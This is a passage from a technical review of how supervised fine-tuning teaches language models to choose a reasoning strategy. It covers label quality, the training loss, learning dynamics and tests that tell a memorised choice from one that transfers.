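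With GPT-4o-mini as the solver, DOTS averaged 66.5% across MATH, the Game of 24, a set of theorem questions and a mixed set of 27 reasoning tasks. The best fixed strategy, writing code and then checking and refining the answer, averaged 63.0%. With Llama-3-70B, the figures were 58.5% and 56.6%. DOTS had a smaller lead over the best fixed strategy on four datasets that supplied no training examples, at 1.7 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.0 with Llama-3-70B.

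The choices also differed between solvers. On MATH, the planner for Llama-3-70B chose code more often than the planner for GPT-4o-mini in all seven topics:

| Topic | Code, GPT-4o-mini | Code, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 57% | 68% |
| Counting and probability | 32% | 41% |
| Algebra | 10% | 23% |
| Geometry | 5% | 24% |

That is the right direction, because code helps Llama-3-70B and slightly hurts GPT-4o-mini. The topic still affects the choice of strategy more than the solver does. Number theory is the only topic in which either planner uses code for most problems.

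Yue and colleagues ran two ablations, each removing one part of the method and retraining, that show what the labels contributed. In one, they trained the planner for GPT-4o-mini on randomly chosen paths, and the average score fell from about 67% to 54%. Most of that loss came from the Game of 24, where the score fell from 65% to 29%. Code works so much better than words on these puzzles that even crude labels would reflect the difference, but scores on the other three datasets also fell by two to six points.

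Removing only the explanations and keeping the searched labels lowered the average to 61%. On MATH, the score fell from 75.4% to 68.2%. GPT-4o-mini scores between the two when it always works step by step, so the planner beat that fixed strategy only when its training labels came with reasons. This is relevant to *StyleBench*, whose one published training example has no reason attached. A weakness of the explanations is that GPT-4o wrote them after seeing which path won, so it would have explained a path that won by luck just as readily.

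### How many tries a label needs

When many paths are each tried only a few times, some will often do well by luck. Suppose each of the twelve paths solves a problem half the time. The chance that a given path succeeds in all four tries is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of the twelve does is 1 − (15/16)¹², or 54%. DOTS uses a second round of runs to filter out these lucky paths, but some will still get through.

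For simplicity, suppose there are only two strategies, and that A solves a certain problem 70% of the time and B 60%. All tries are independent, and the label goes to whichever strategy succeeds more often.

With one try each, the label is right if only A succeeds, which has probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and wrong if only B succeeds, which has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The remaining 54% of cases are ties, where both succeed or both fail. For more tries, the same calculation covers every possible pair of totals.

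| Tries per strategy | Right label | Tie | Wrong label | Wrong if a coin settles ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 54.0% | 18.0% | 45% |
| 8 | 56.5% | 18.9% | 24.5% | 34% |
| 64 | 86.4% | 3.6% | 9.9% | 12% |

Choosing a label from one try of each strategy is hardly better than tossing a coin. Increasing the tries from one to eight raises the share of wrong labels, because many ties become decisions, some of them wrong. Even with 64 tries, about one label in ten is wrong. Trying two strategies 64 times each on 3,000 problems would take 384,000 attempts.

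A coin is also a generous way of settling ties. DOTS and *StyleBench* both favour the shorter strategy, which could be B.

Labelling errors are most frequent when the two strategies are about equally accurate, which is also when they do the least harm. Choosing B over A here lowers accuracy on that problem by ten points. If A solved the problem 90% of the time and B 20%, choosing B would lower it by 70 points, but eight tries with each strategy would produce a tie or a wrong label on fewer than one in a thousand such problems. A trainer can therefore keep only the problems with a large measured gap. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) does this for the choice between thinking and not thinking, as preparation for reinforcement learning. It samples each question several times in each mode, builds separate sets for Qwen3-4B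 and Qwen3-8B, and keeps questions on which one mode is clearly more accurate. The cut-off is looser for the 8B model because its two modes differ less. Filtering leaves out problems on which either strategy would do, although these may be very common in use.

### Measuring which examples help a model

In *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025; published in conference proceedings in March 2026) adapted labels to the solver less directly. (They are a different team from the one that developed chain of draft.) Their method, TATA, teaches a model to choose between chain of thought and tool-integrated reasoning, in which the model alternates between text and Python and reads the output of each piece of code.

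TATA doesn't count how often each strategy solves a problem. It measures how much a worked solution in each style helps the model with other problems:

1. Xu and colleagues took correct step-by-step solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, about 7,500 problems each. GPT-4o rewrote the solutions with the same logic but with Python for the calculations.
2. They grouped each dataset's questions into 100 clusters by meaning and took the central question of each cluster as an "anchor".
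3. For each training problem, they put the step-by-step solution into the prompt as an example and had the base model answer the 100 anchors. The share of correct answers is the problem's chain-of-thought score. The Python version of the solution gives its tool score in the same way.

If the model answers 62 anchors correctly after the step-by-step example and 55 after the Python one, the difference of +7 favours chain of thought. An example in the prompt should act a little like fine-tuning on that example, so the scores should predict which version will be more useful in training. This is a reasonable guess, but usefulness in training is different from s*(x, m). A problem could be much easier to solve with code even if its step-by-step solution is more useful for training.

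All the base models leaned towards chain of thought on GSM8K and towards tools on MATH, so Xu and colleagues made these the defaults. The training set includes step-by-step solutions for every GSM8K problem, and adds Python solutions if the score difference is low enough. It includes Python solutions for every MATH problem, and adds step-by-step ones if the difference is high enough. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, roughly 30% of GSM8K problems and 35% of MATH problems meet the cut-off and appear in both styles. The label therefore depends mostly on which dataset a problem comes from, as it would if someone had sorted the problems by type, and the model's own scores only determine which problems appear in both styles.

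Xu and colleagues fine-tuned seven base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and LLaMA-3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each fine-tuned model with two other versions of the same base model, one trained only on step-by-step solutions and one only on Python solutions (the tools-only model). The results for LLaMA-3-8B are typical. GSM8K and MATH are in-domain, and the other four benchmarks supplied no training problems. The last column shows the number of times the TATA model ran code divided by the number for the tools-only model, a rough measure of how often the TATA model chose tools.

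| Benchmark | Steps only | Tools only | TATA | Code runs relative to tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.7% | 81.7% | 84.0% | 4% |
| MATH | 46.5% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 93% |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 91.6% | 87.8% | 91.8% | 11% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 81.6% | 77.8% | 82.7% | 8% |
| CollegeMath | 30.2% | 30.5% | 34.2% | 89% |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3% | 21.9% | 21.5% | 94% |
| Average | 58.0% | 59.3% | 61.5% | 50% |

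TATA has learned to choose a strategy. It almost never runs code on simple word problems but nearly always does on harder maths, and this pattern holds on benchmarks it was not trained on. Across the seven base models, TATA beat the better of the two single-strategy versions by 0.1 points (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) to 2.4 points (Qwen2.5-3B). It also ran about half as much code as the tools-only version.

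It is less clear how much of this reflects the aptitude of the particular model. A rule that picks the better single-strategy version for each benchmark would average 61.1% for LLaMA-3-8B, just below TATA. For the other six models, it would match TATA or beat it by up to 0.9 points. The six benchmarks each consist of either school word problems or advanced maths. The rule has an advantage because it uses the test results, but the comparison suggests that TATA's accuracy is about what a model would get by telling these two groups apart.

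Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a sharper test because it does slightly better with tools even on the two sets of simple word problems (95.4% against 94.8% on MAWPS, and 89.4% against 87.9% on SVAMP). If the labels followed its aptitude, it should have learned to run code on these problems. Instead, after TATA training, it ran code about a tenth as often as the tools-only version, as the other models did.

Xu and colleagues' ablations on LLaMA-3-8B also suggest that the model-specific scores add little. When they kept the dataset defaults and the number of exceptions but picked the exceptions at random, the average was 61.0%, against 61.5% for TATA. That difference is about the standard error of one such average, given the sizes of the test sets. When they dropped the defaults and used the scores alone to give each problem a single style, the average was 60.2%, lower than with the defaults and random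 exceptions.

Training Qwen2.5-0.5B on data selected for other models tests directly whether labels need to fit the solver. It averaged 45.0% with its own selection, 44.6% with Qwen2.5-7B's, and 44.1% with LLaMA-3-8B's. This order fits the theory, since the selection for the more distantly related model gave the worst result, but the differences are again small. GPT-Select, a baseline in which a GPT model makes the selection, did much worse at 40.3%. Training the same model on either single style gave better results (44.4% for steps and 42.4% for tools), so selection by a strong model can be worse than no selection.

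### Showing every problem both ways

A trainer who distrusts all these labels can train the model on every problem solved with every strategy. The data then contain no information about which strategy suits which problem, so any preference the model has between strategies must come from somewhere else.

Xu and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-3-8B, training it on all the step-by-step solutions and all the Python ones. The training set was larger than TATA's, but average accuracy was 58.2%, lower than with tools alone. The model also ran code more often on GSM8K (0.83 times per problem), where code slightly lowers accuracy, than on MATH (0.51 times), where code raises it by almost ten points.

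Paired examples work better when something other than the examples determines which mode the model uses. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose users decide whether it thinks before answering. In mixed training data, the long thinking examples could dominate, and the model would sometimes think when a user had asked it not to. Its developers therefore gave each prompt both a thinking and a non-thinking answer, so that only the user's instruction reliably indicated which mode to use. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) uses the same pairing before reinforcement learning, on the grounds that labels from people or another model would introduce outside assumptions about which questions need thought.

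## What the training loss teaches about the choice

SFT trains the model to predict strategy labels. Even if every label were right, a model that predicts them well can still choose strategies poorly. Some behaviour that looks like memorisation follows from the training loss alone.

### Matching the label frequencies

Suppose the model can find no feature that separates the problems in some group, so it gives them all the same probabilities. Let qₛ be the share of the group labelled with strategy s, and pₛ the probability the model gives to s. The average loss over the group is

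−Σₛ qₛ log pₛ = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how mixed they are and doesn't depend on the model. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the label frequencies. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when they match. If 62% of the labels are "chain of draft", a model that gives it a probability of 62% has an average loss of 0.664, counting all the other strategies as one. A model that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.756, because it leaves a probability of only 1% for the other 38% of the labels.

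The training updates balance at the same point. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the gradient for each token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, p. Training pushes the score of the token in the example up by 1 − p and the score of every other token down by that token's p. When the model gives "chain of draft" a probability of 62%, each example with that label pushes its score up by 0.38, and each example with a different label pushes it down by 0.62. If 62 of a hundred examples have the "chain of draft" label, their upward pushes cancel the downward pushes from the other 38.

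If no feature of a problem helps to predict its label, the model learns the proportions of labels in the whole training set. If some features help, it learns separate proportions for each kind of problem. With enough passes through a small training set, it can also memorise each problem's label from its exact wording. The selector in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), which decides how several models should work together on a problem, showed signs of this memorisation. Its loss kept falling on the training problems while rising on held-out ones.

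### Learning a difference without acting on it

Suppose a training set has two types of problem, with two thirds of the problems in the first type. Chain of draft is the label for 62% of the first type and 51% of the second. Overall, it has about 58% of the labels, as it did in *StyleBench*.

A selector that has learned this difference perfectly gives chain of draft a probability of 62% on one type and 51% on the other. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option, it picks chain of draft for every problem. So does a selector that has learned only which label is most common. Lopsided choices alone therefore don't prove memorisation, and a researcher would have to look at the two selectors' probabilities to tell them apart.

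Training also puts little pressure on the model to learn the difference. If the other strategies are again counted as one, a selector that uses only the overall proportions has an average loss of 0.679, and a selector that uses both frequencies has 0.674. That improvement of less than 1% would be hard to see on a training curve.

Guo and colleagues ran their benchmark at temperature zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. If their selector ran the same way, accurate probabilities alone could explain why chain of draft made up a larger share of its choices than of its labels.

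*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) provides a real example, although its selectors choose among models instead of strategies. Four Gemma 4 models of different sizes answered each query, and the label was the smallest model whose answer got full marks from a judge model. The smallest of the four accounted for 79.3% of the labels. Garg and Sagtani trained three selectors on 12,000 queries and tested them on 3,000 more. The table adds a Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual label, averaged over the test queries. A lower score is better.

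| Selector | Labels predicted correctly | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall proportions only | 79.3% | 0.355 |
| Logistic regression on simple text features | 79.27% | 0.353 |
| Small neural network on the same features | 79.30% | 0.362 |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 79.40% | 0.332 |

(The first Brier score follows from the label shares and is not in the paper.)

All three selectors chose the smallest model almost every time. Logistic regression scored 79.30% both when Garg and Sagtani replaced its features with random numbers and when they shuffled the labels. They conclude that the label proportions entirely caused the collapse and that the features carried no signal. But greedy selection can collapse this way even when the features are informative. DistilBERT's Brier score suggests that its probabilities varied usefully from query to query, but too little to change many choices.

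*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports a similar pattern in selectors that choose among models. On hard queries that only a few models could answer, the selectors picked the model with the best overall record far more often than it was one of those few. The paper attributes this to selectors learning coarse patterns of ability instead of differences between individual queries. Greedy decoding would exaggerate any such tendency.

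### What the loss leaves out

Cross-entropy penalises every wrong choice of strategy equally at a given confidence, however little the mistake reduces accuracy. Suppose that on 90 problems out of 100, strategy A succeeds 80% of the time and strategy B 78%, while on the other 10, A succeeds 80% of the time and B only 10%. The label is A on all 100 problems. A selector that picks A on the 90 and B on the 10 matches 90% of the labels but lowers accuracy by 7 points (10% × 70) compared with always picking A. A selector that does the opposite matches only 10% of the labels but lowers accuracy by just 1.8 points (90% × 2). If both are equally confident, the first selector has a much lower training loss.

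The loss also doesn't depend on which wrong strategy the model prefers. Suppose strategy A, the training label, solves a problem 70% of the time, B 65% and C 5%. Two models both give A a probability of 60%, but one gives the remaining 40% to B and the other gives it to C. Both have a loss of 0.51 on this problem. If they sample their choices, the first will solve it 68% of the time and the second 44%. SFT doesn't run the strategy a model chooses to check whether it solves the problem.

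For the same reason, labels can go out of date while the model trains. In Sel and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo on the Game of 24, search worked no better than step-by-step reasoning before fine-tuning but far better afterwards. A trainer who based the labels on the original model would have found the two methods tied and, if they preferred short answers, would have chosen step-by-step reasoning.

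The training signal for the choice can also be weak when an example contains both the choice and the solution. If one strategy token comes before 500 reasoning tokens, it has 1/501, or about 0.2%, of the weight in an averaged loss. This small weight doesn't change the best probabilities for that token, which are still the label frequencies. But training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and the strategy token shares the network's parameters with the 500 others, so the model may learn the choice poorly. This can't explain the *StyleBench* result if all the training examples looked like the published one, which contains a label and no solution.

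Some ways of averaging the loss do change what the model learns. *VCORE* (2025) writes the standard loss as an average over the tokens of each response, which gives the strategy token more weight in short responses than in long ones. Suppose half the labels go to a strategy that takes 50 tokens and half to one that takes 500. The strategy token has a weight of 1/51 in the short examples and 1/501 in the long ones, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the short strategy a probability of about 91% rather than 50%. A trainer can avoid this by dividing every response's summed loss by the same number.

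### How one example affects another

The label frequencies describe where training ends up if it runs long enough on enough data. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied what happens along the way, by asking how training on one example changes the model's predictions on another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, develops the same analysis. For a small update, the change in the log-probabilities on the second example is approximately

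−η · A · K · G

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the example's label. K measures how similarly the network processes the two inputs, in the sense that the same weights affect its output on both. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities still sum to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that in a language model the formula applies directly to the first token of the output, which is a natural place for a strategy label.

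Ren illustrates K with a network that recognises handwritten digits. One update on a picture of a 4 also made the network more likely to answer "4" for a picture of a 9, which looks similar, but had almost no effect on a picture of a 0. By the same logic, training a selector on one long multiplication labelled "code" should make it more likely to choose code for problems it treats as similar. Those might be problems that need exact arithmetic, or just problems with many digits. The formula allows both, but the choices would transfer only if the similarity is based on the need for exact arithmetic.

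G, the gap between the prediction and the label, changes during training. Ren tracked a small classifier on artificial data with known label probabilities, including examples whose assigned label was not the most likely one. Predictions on these examples first moved towards the true probabilities because of updates from similar examples. Once the network had learned the similar examples, their gaps shrank and they had less influence. The predictions then moved towards the assigned labels, which the network had nearly memorised by the end of training. A selector trained on noisy strategy labels might behave the same way, in which case stopping early would give better probabilities than training to the end.

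Ren and Sutherland also fine-tuned six language models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts and answers. As training went on, the models became steadily more likely to answer a prompt with the response to a different training prompt. They suggest this may cause some hallucinations.

Guo and colleagues cite this work to explain why their selector fell back on chain of draft. It offers a mechanism by which a common label could spread to problems it doesn't suit. But Ren and Sutherland did not study strategy labels, and a model can generalise only because training on one input also affects its responses to similar ones, so their analysis doesn't imply that SFT cannot teach a model to choose a strategy.

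### A theory of learning from worked steps

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse a simplified model of training on reasoning traces. Each task is a linear regression in which the learner must recover D hidden numbers from noisy examples. The reasoning trace to imitate is K steps of gradient descent, which improves an estimate a little at a time. The learner is a single attention layer without the usual softmax. Training adjusts only one of its matrices, to minimise the squared error in predicting each next step. The analysis applies in the limit where the number of tasks, the number of examples per task and D all grow in proportion.

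Their main result concerns what happens when the trained model continues for more steps than it saw in training. This depends on the number of examples per task relative to D, and on a training budget, which is the number of tasks times K − 1, divided by D. If the budget is greater than both 1 and D divided by the number of examples per task, the model has learned the procedure exactly and can continue it correctly beyond the training length. With D = 96 and plenty of examples per task, this takes about 96 tasks with two-step traces or 24 tasks with five-step traces.

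Below the threshold, the error may stay bounded, grow with the square of the number of steps, or grow exponentially. When each task has few examples, increasing the budget can change the error's growth from quadratic to exponential before it improves. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same worsening and recovery in attention models with all their weights trained, including one with softmax.

In this theory, the model learns to execute one procedure and never chooses between two, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether strategy labels teach selection. The theorem does explain why worked steps are such informative training data, because each step after the first adds constraints on the rule the model has to learn.

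Takanami and Pehlevan also give an analogy that applies to strategy selection. If a model is trained to sort using only lists without repeated numbers, the examples fit both sorting the list and removing duplicates before sorting. Strategy labels can be ambiguous in the same way. If every problem labelled "code" happens to contain large numbers, then "use code for large numbers" and "use code when you would probably make a mistake without it" have the same training loss, and more examples of the same kind won't separate them.

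### Remedies

Trainers can *balance the labels* by giving rare ones more weight. In the example with two types of problem, suppose there is only one alternative to chain of draft. Balancing lowers the probability of chain of draft on the second type from 51% to about 43%, so a greedy selector picks the alternative there. Agreement with the labels falls slightly, from 58.3% to 57.7%, but the choices now reflect the difference the model has learned between the two types.

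Garg and Sagtani tried this with their model selectors, and agreement fell much further, from 79.3% to 41.6%. The balanced selector identified 55% of the queries that needed the largest model, compared with none before, but only 47% of those that the smallest could handle. Averaged over the four labels, it was right 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the features carried some signal, but not much. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a selector decides which of a network's layers to run. None of the measures against collapse improved on the ordinary network in the setting tested. Balancing makes choices more varied, which helps only if the model can tell which problems need the rarer option. Neither study involved reasoning strategies.

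*Soft labels* replace the single right answer with a target for each strategy based on its success rate. If A succeeds 70% of the time and B 60%, the targets are about 54% and 46%, so a lucky run for B distorts the targets less than it would if it made B the single right answer. In image classification, Ren averaged a network's predictions over the course of training and used them as soft labels for a second network. With 20% of the original labels deliberately wrong, accuracy on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, rose from 30.5% to 40.8%. The selectors of Guo, Ning and Yue and their colleagues all learned from a single chosen strategy per problem, so their results provide little evidence about soft labels.

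But accurate success rates don't guarantee good choices. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes work by Lai and Ye on selectors that predict a score for each model and choose the model with the highest score. When several models are nearly tied, small errors in the scores decide the choice, and these selectors increasingly pick the most expensive model as the budget grows.

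A trainer who knows every strategy's success rate can also *charge for bad choices* directly, by minimising the expected loss of accuracy:

Σₛ π(s | x) · (a_best − aₛ)

Here aₛ is the success rate of strategy s on the problem and a_best is the highest of these rates. In the earlier example with success rates of 70%, 65% and 5%, the model that leans towards B would lose 2 points and the one that leans towards C would lose 26, although both have the same cross-entropy. Yue and colleagues estimated such success rates in their search, but used them only to filter problems and pick labels. Adding a penalty for tokens brings back some of the difficulty. The survey warns that a single blended score can't distinguish a safe choice that uses many tokens from a wrong one that uses few.

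Putting extra weight on the strategy token addresses the 0.2% problem. Researchers have mostly tried this on other short, important parts of an output. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) computes separate losses for the reasoning and the final safety label, so that long reasoning doesn't outweigh the label. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) separates reasoning from answers in models that take both images and text, and *Omne-R1* (2025) weights reasoning tokens much less than tool calls. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to strategy selection. It adds a separate loss on the first token for a model that chooses between long and short reasoning, but it does so during reinforcement learning.

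General-purpose weighting schemes could give strategy tokens even less weight. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes a scheme that reduces a token's weight exponentially as its loss rises relative to the median loss. A token with four times the median loss gets about a twentieth of the weight of a median one. Strategy tokens tend to have a high loss because their labels are mixed, so this scheme would reduce their weight. Other schemes in the same survey give uncertain tokens more weight. A trainer who wants the strategy token to count for more should therefore mark it explicitly.

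Writing a rationale before choosing is the remedy with the most direct evidence on strategy choice. Yue and colleagues' planner did worse when they removed the explanations but kept the labels. The training loss suggests a possible reason. A selector that outputs the label directly has to match label frequencies using only what it can extract from the problem in one step. If it first writes that a problem needs exact arithmetic with large numbers, it can use that sentence when choosing, and "code" may be the label for 95% of the problems that share it. A greedy selector would then choose code for those problems, even if code were rare in the training set overall.

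## How to tell a memorised choice from one that transfers

A written reason can itself be a memorised phrase that the model attaches to a familiar type of problem. To find out whether a choice of strategy transfers, a tester has to change something that stayed the same throughout training. Five changes are useful:

| What changes | A memorised choice | A choice that transfers |
|---|---|---|
| The problems are of a kind absent from training | Follows the most common label, or the label of training problems that look similar | Still beats the best fixed strategy |
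| The wording changes but the best strategy doesn't | Often changes | Stays the same |
| The wording barely changes but the best strategy does | Stays the same | Changes |
| The solver has different abilities | Stays the same | Shifts towards what the new solver does well |
| The list includes a strategy added after training | Ignores the new strategy, or uses it regardless of the problem | Uses it where it works better |

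Guo and colleagues tried none of these on the *StyleBench* selectors.

A poor selector can pass some of the tests by accident. One that always picks chain of draft will make the same choice however the problem is worded, and one that picks at random will often make different choices on two nearly identical problems. Passing both tests is much harder without responding to whatever makes a strategy work.

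A new solver or strategy is a fair test only if the selector has some information about it. A separate selector that reads only the problem can't detect that the solver has been replaced, so the tester has to supply something like the new solver's results on a few dozen problems. A model that selects for itself might not need this. For example, when Sel and colleagues' fine-tuning made GPT-3.5-Turbo much better at searching, a model that selected well would have started choosing search. For an added strategy, the tester can put a description in the prompt, along with a decoy that sounds just as good but doesn't work. A selector that simply favours new options will pick both.

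Most published tests change the problem and measure whether a model solves it, not which strategy it picks. Their designs are still useful, and some of their results are relevant to what fine-tuning teaches.

### Small changes to a puzzle

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from what they say. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on these puzzles, then made small changes to them and measured

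memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100, and 54 of those 90 after the change, its consistency ratio is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. This score means that the model solved 36 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

Some of the changes replaced all or part of one person's statement, which changed the answer but not the kind of reasoning needed. Others changed only the language, such as the names or the order of the statements. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score was around 50%. Accuracy generally fell less when the language changed than when a statement changed. But when the puzzle said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, perhaps because the models still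 used the usual meaning of "knight".

The same training also made the models better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally raised accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from near zero.

As Llama-3-8B was trained, its memorisation score rose, but the share of solved puzzles that it failed after they were changed fell. This is possible because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, if accuracy rises from 30% to 90% and the share failed falls from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.45. So a high memorisation score on the training set doesn't mean that a model has only memorised.

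Adapted to strategy selection, this score would be the share of problems on which the selector picks a good strategy for the original wording but not when the problem is reworded.

### Accuracy before memorisation

In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of memorisation while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on worked solutions from GSM8K and MATH. A model can answer a training problem correctly by reproducing the solution it was trained on or by producing a different one, and only the second suggests a more general ability.

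They counted a solution as memorised once its perplexity fell below a threshold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is 1 when the model predicts every token with certainty. For each training problem,

pre-memorisation accuracy = min(best accuracy in any epoch before memorisation, current accuracy)

Suppose a solution counts as memorised once its perplexity falls below 1.2. Over three epochs, a model's accuracy on a problem is 20%, 60% and 100%, while the solution's perplexity is 1.8, 1.4 and 1.05. The model has memorised the solution by the third epoch, so the 100% is excluded and the pre-memorisation accuracy is 60%.

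Averaged over the training set, this number explained between 88% and 97% of the variation in test accuracy across training runs, depending on the model and dataset. Ordinary training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, since several runs came close to 100% on the training problems but differed widely on the test. Kang and colleagues chose the threshold to fit test results, but a value chosen from one to three runs also worked for other runs.

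The model's answers were also more fragile on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. When Kang and colleagues made the model start its solution with "First" or "We know that", its accuracy on training problems dropped from nearly perfect, and it dropped most on these problems.

The test problems came from the same datasets as the training problems, so the measure predicts success on familiar kinds of problem but provides little evidence about transfer. It also doesn't work for bare strategy labels, because a model can't give a correct one-word output such as "code" without reproducing the training example. A trainer who includes reasons with the labels could use the measure by checking whether the model reaches the right label through its own reasons before it starts repeating those in the data.

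### When the familiar method stops working

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a problem looks almost the same but needs a different method. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. Both edits were small, but one left the original method usable and the other made it fail. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by five of the 18 models tested, all five from 2024 or early 2025.

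| Model | Original | Edited, same method works | Edited, same method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The problems in the last column are also harder, so misapplied methods explain only part of the drop. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. With so few errors, the difference between the models means little.

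In one of these errors, ten people sit at a round table and three of them give presentations. The original problem is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited version puts the presenters in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Claude reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. The correct answer is 1/36, because the second presenter also has to sit between the other two.

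Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models when the same method worked. When it didn't, most models gained less than five points, because the example misled them on many problems they had previously solved.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on the familiar method. In one set of problems, the training examples are polynomials that a solver can factor after listing the possible rational roots. One test problem, x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, has no rational roots, but the substitution x = t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic in t⁵.

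Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 1,000 problems in each of seven settings like this. Accuracy rose on problems that suited the familiar method but stayed near zero on most of those that needed a new one. Accuracy in one setting improved by ten points, but the model was still using the familiar method, which happened to work on some of the easier test problems.

Most of these failures don't show that the model chose badly, since a small model may not be able to carry out the substitution. A tester could check by naming the method in the prompt. If the model then succeeded, its problem was choosing the method. The results on finding the rank of a matrix are more telling, because before training the model solved about 70% of the test problems that were supposed to need a new method. Training raised accuracy on the familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on the test problems by 30, so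 the model lost the use of an approach that had worked. This training used GRPO, so learning from rewards doesn't by itself prevent such a loss.

### Misleading words

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, tested the effect of a surface cue. They asked models whether the Pythagorean theorem applies to a triangle, varied the size of one angle, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The right answer is "yes" only at 90°. Adding the words "right angle" to the question made models favour "yes" at other angles too. The same design would work for strategies. For example, a test could add the word "calculate" to a problem that needs no calculation and check whether the selector switches to code.

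Peng and colleagues' error counts give little support for their claim that ordinary SFT on problems and solutions makes models apply theorems without checking the theorems' conditions. Across two models and four problem sets, ordinary SFT increased such errors in three cases, reduced them in four and made no difference in one.

They then trained models on descriptions of theorems instead of worked problems. Each description states when the theorem applies and gives a case where it doesn't. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH test problems.

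| Model | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Theorem training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

Better checking of conditions probably explains only part of this improvement. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, theorem training beat ordinary SFT by 16 points, but errors of this kind fell only from 48 to 43 per 100 answers. For Mistral-7B, they fell from 57 to 56. Theorem training may also have damaged the model's existing abilities less than ordinary SFT did. In the one model that Peng and colleagues examined, it changed the internal response to the same prompts about a third as much.

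Comparable training data for strategy selection would state when each strategy works and include problems where it looks suitable but fails.

### New rules and new kinds of problem

A tester can also create unfamiliar problems by changing the rules, as Chu and colleagues did when comparing SFT with RL. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) alters the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. Under one rule, every result changes sign, so 123 + 10 = −133. Under another, two digits swap places throughout. The model gets several sums worked under a hidden rule and has to apply that rule to a new sum.

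O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 sets of eight examples per rule. Training it on a single rule lowered its accuracy on all the others. When they trained it on eight rules and tested it on the ninth, accuracy fell by 25.5 points for swapped digits and rose by only 0.4 for modular arithmetic, which keeps the remainder after division. The exception was the change of sign, where accuracy rose by 31.3 points. They conclude that fine-tuning taught surface patterns rather than a general skill for working out rules.

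The baseline weakens this conclusion a little. O'Brien and colleagues say they fine-tuned the base model but compared it with the Instruct version, which has had further training. Some of the losses may therefore come from the different starting point. Ordinary arithmetic also gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions by coincidence, so a model can lose points just by no longer using it by default.

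In a separate test without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B had trouble overriding a familiar cue. With eight examples in the prompt, it scored about 21% when the usual symbols had swapped meanings, such as + for multiplication. It could learn new symbols from examples, scoring 88% when letters stood for the operations.

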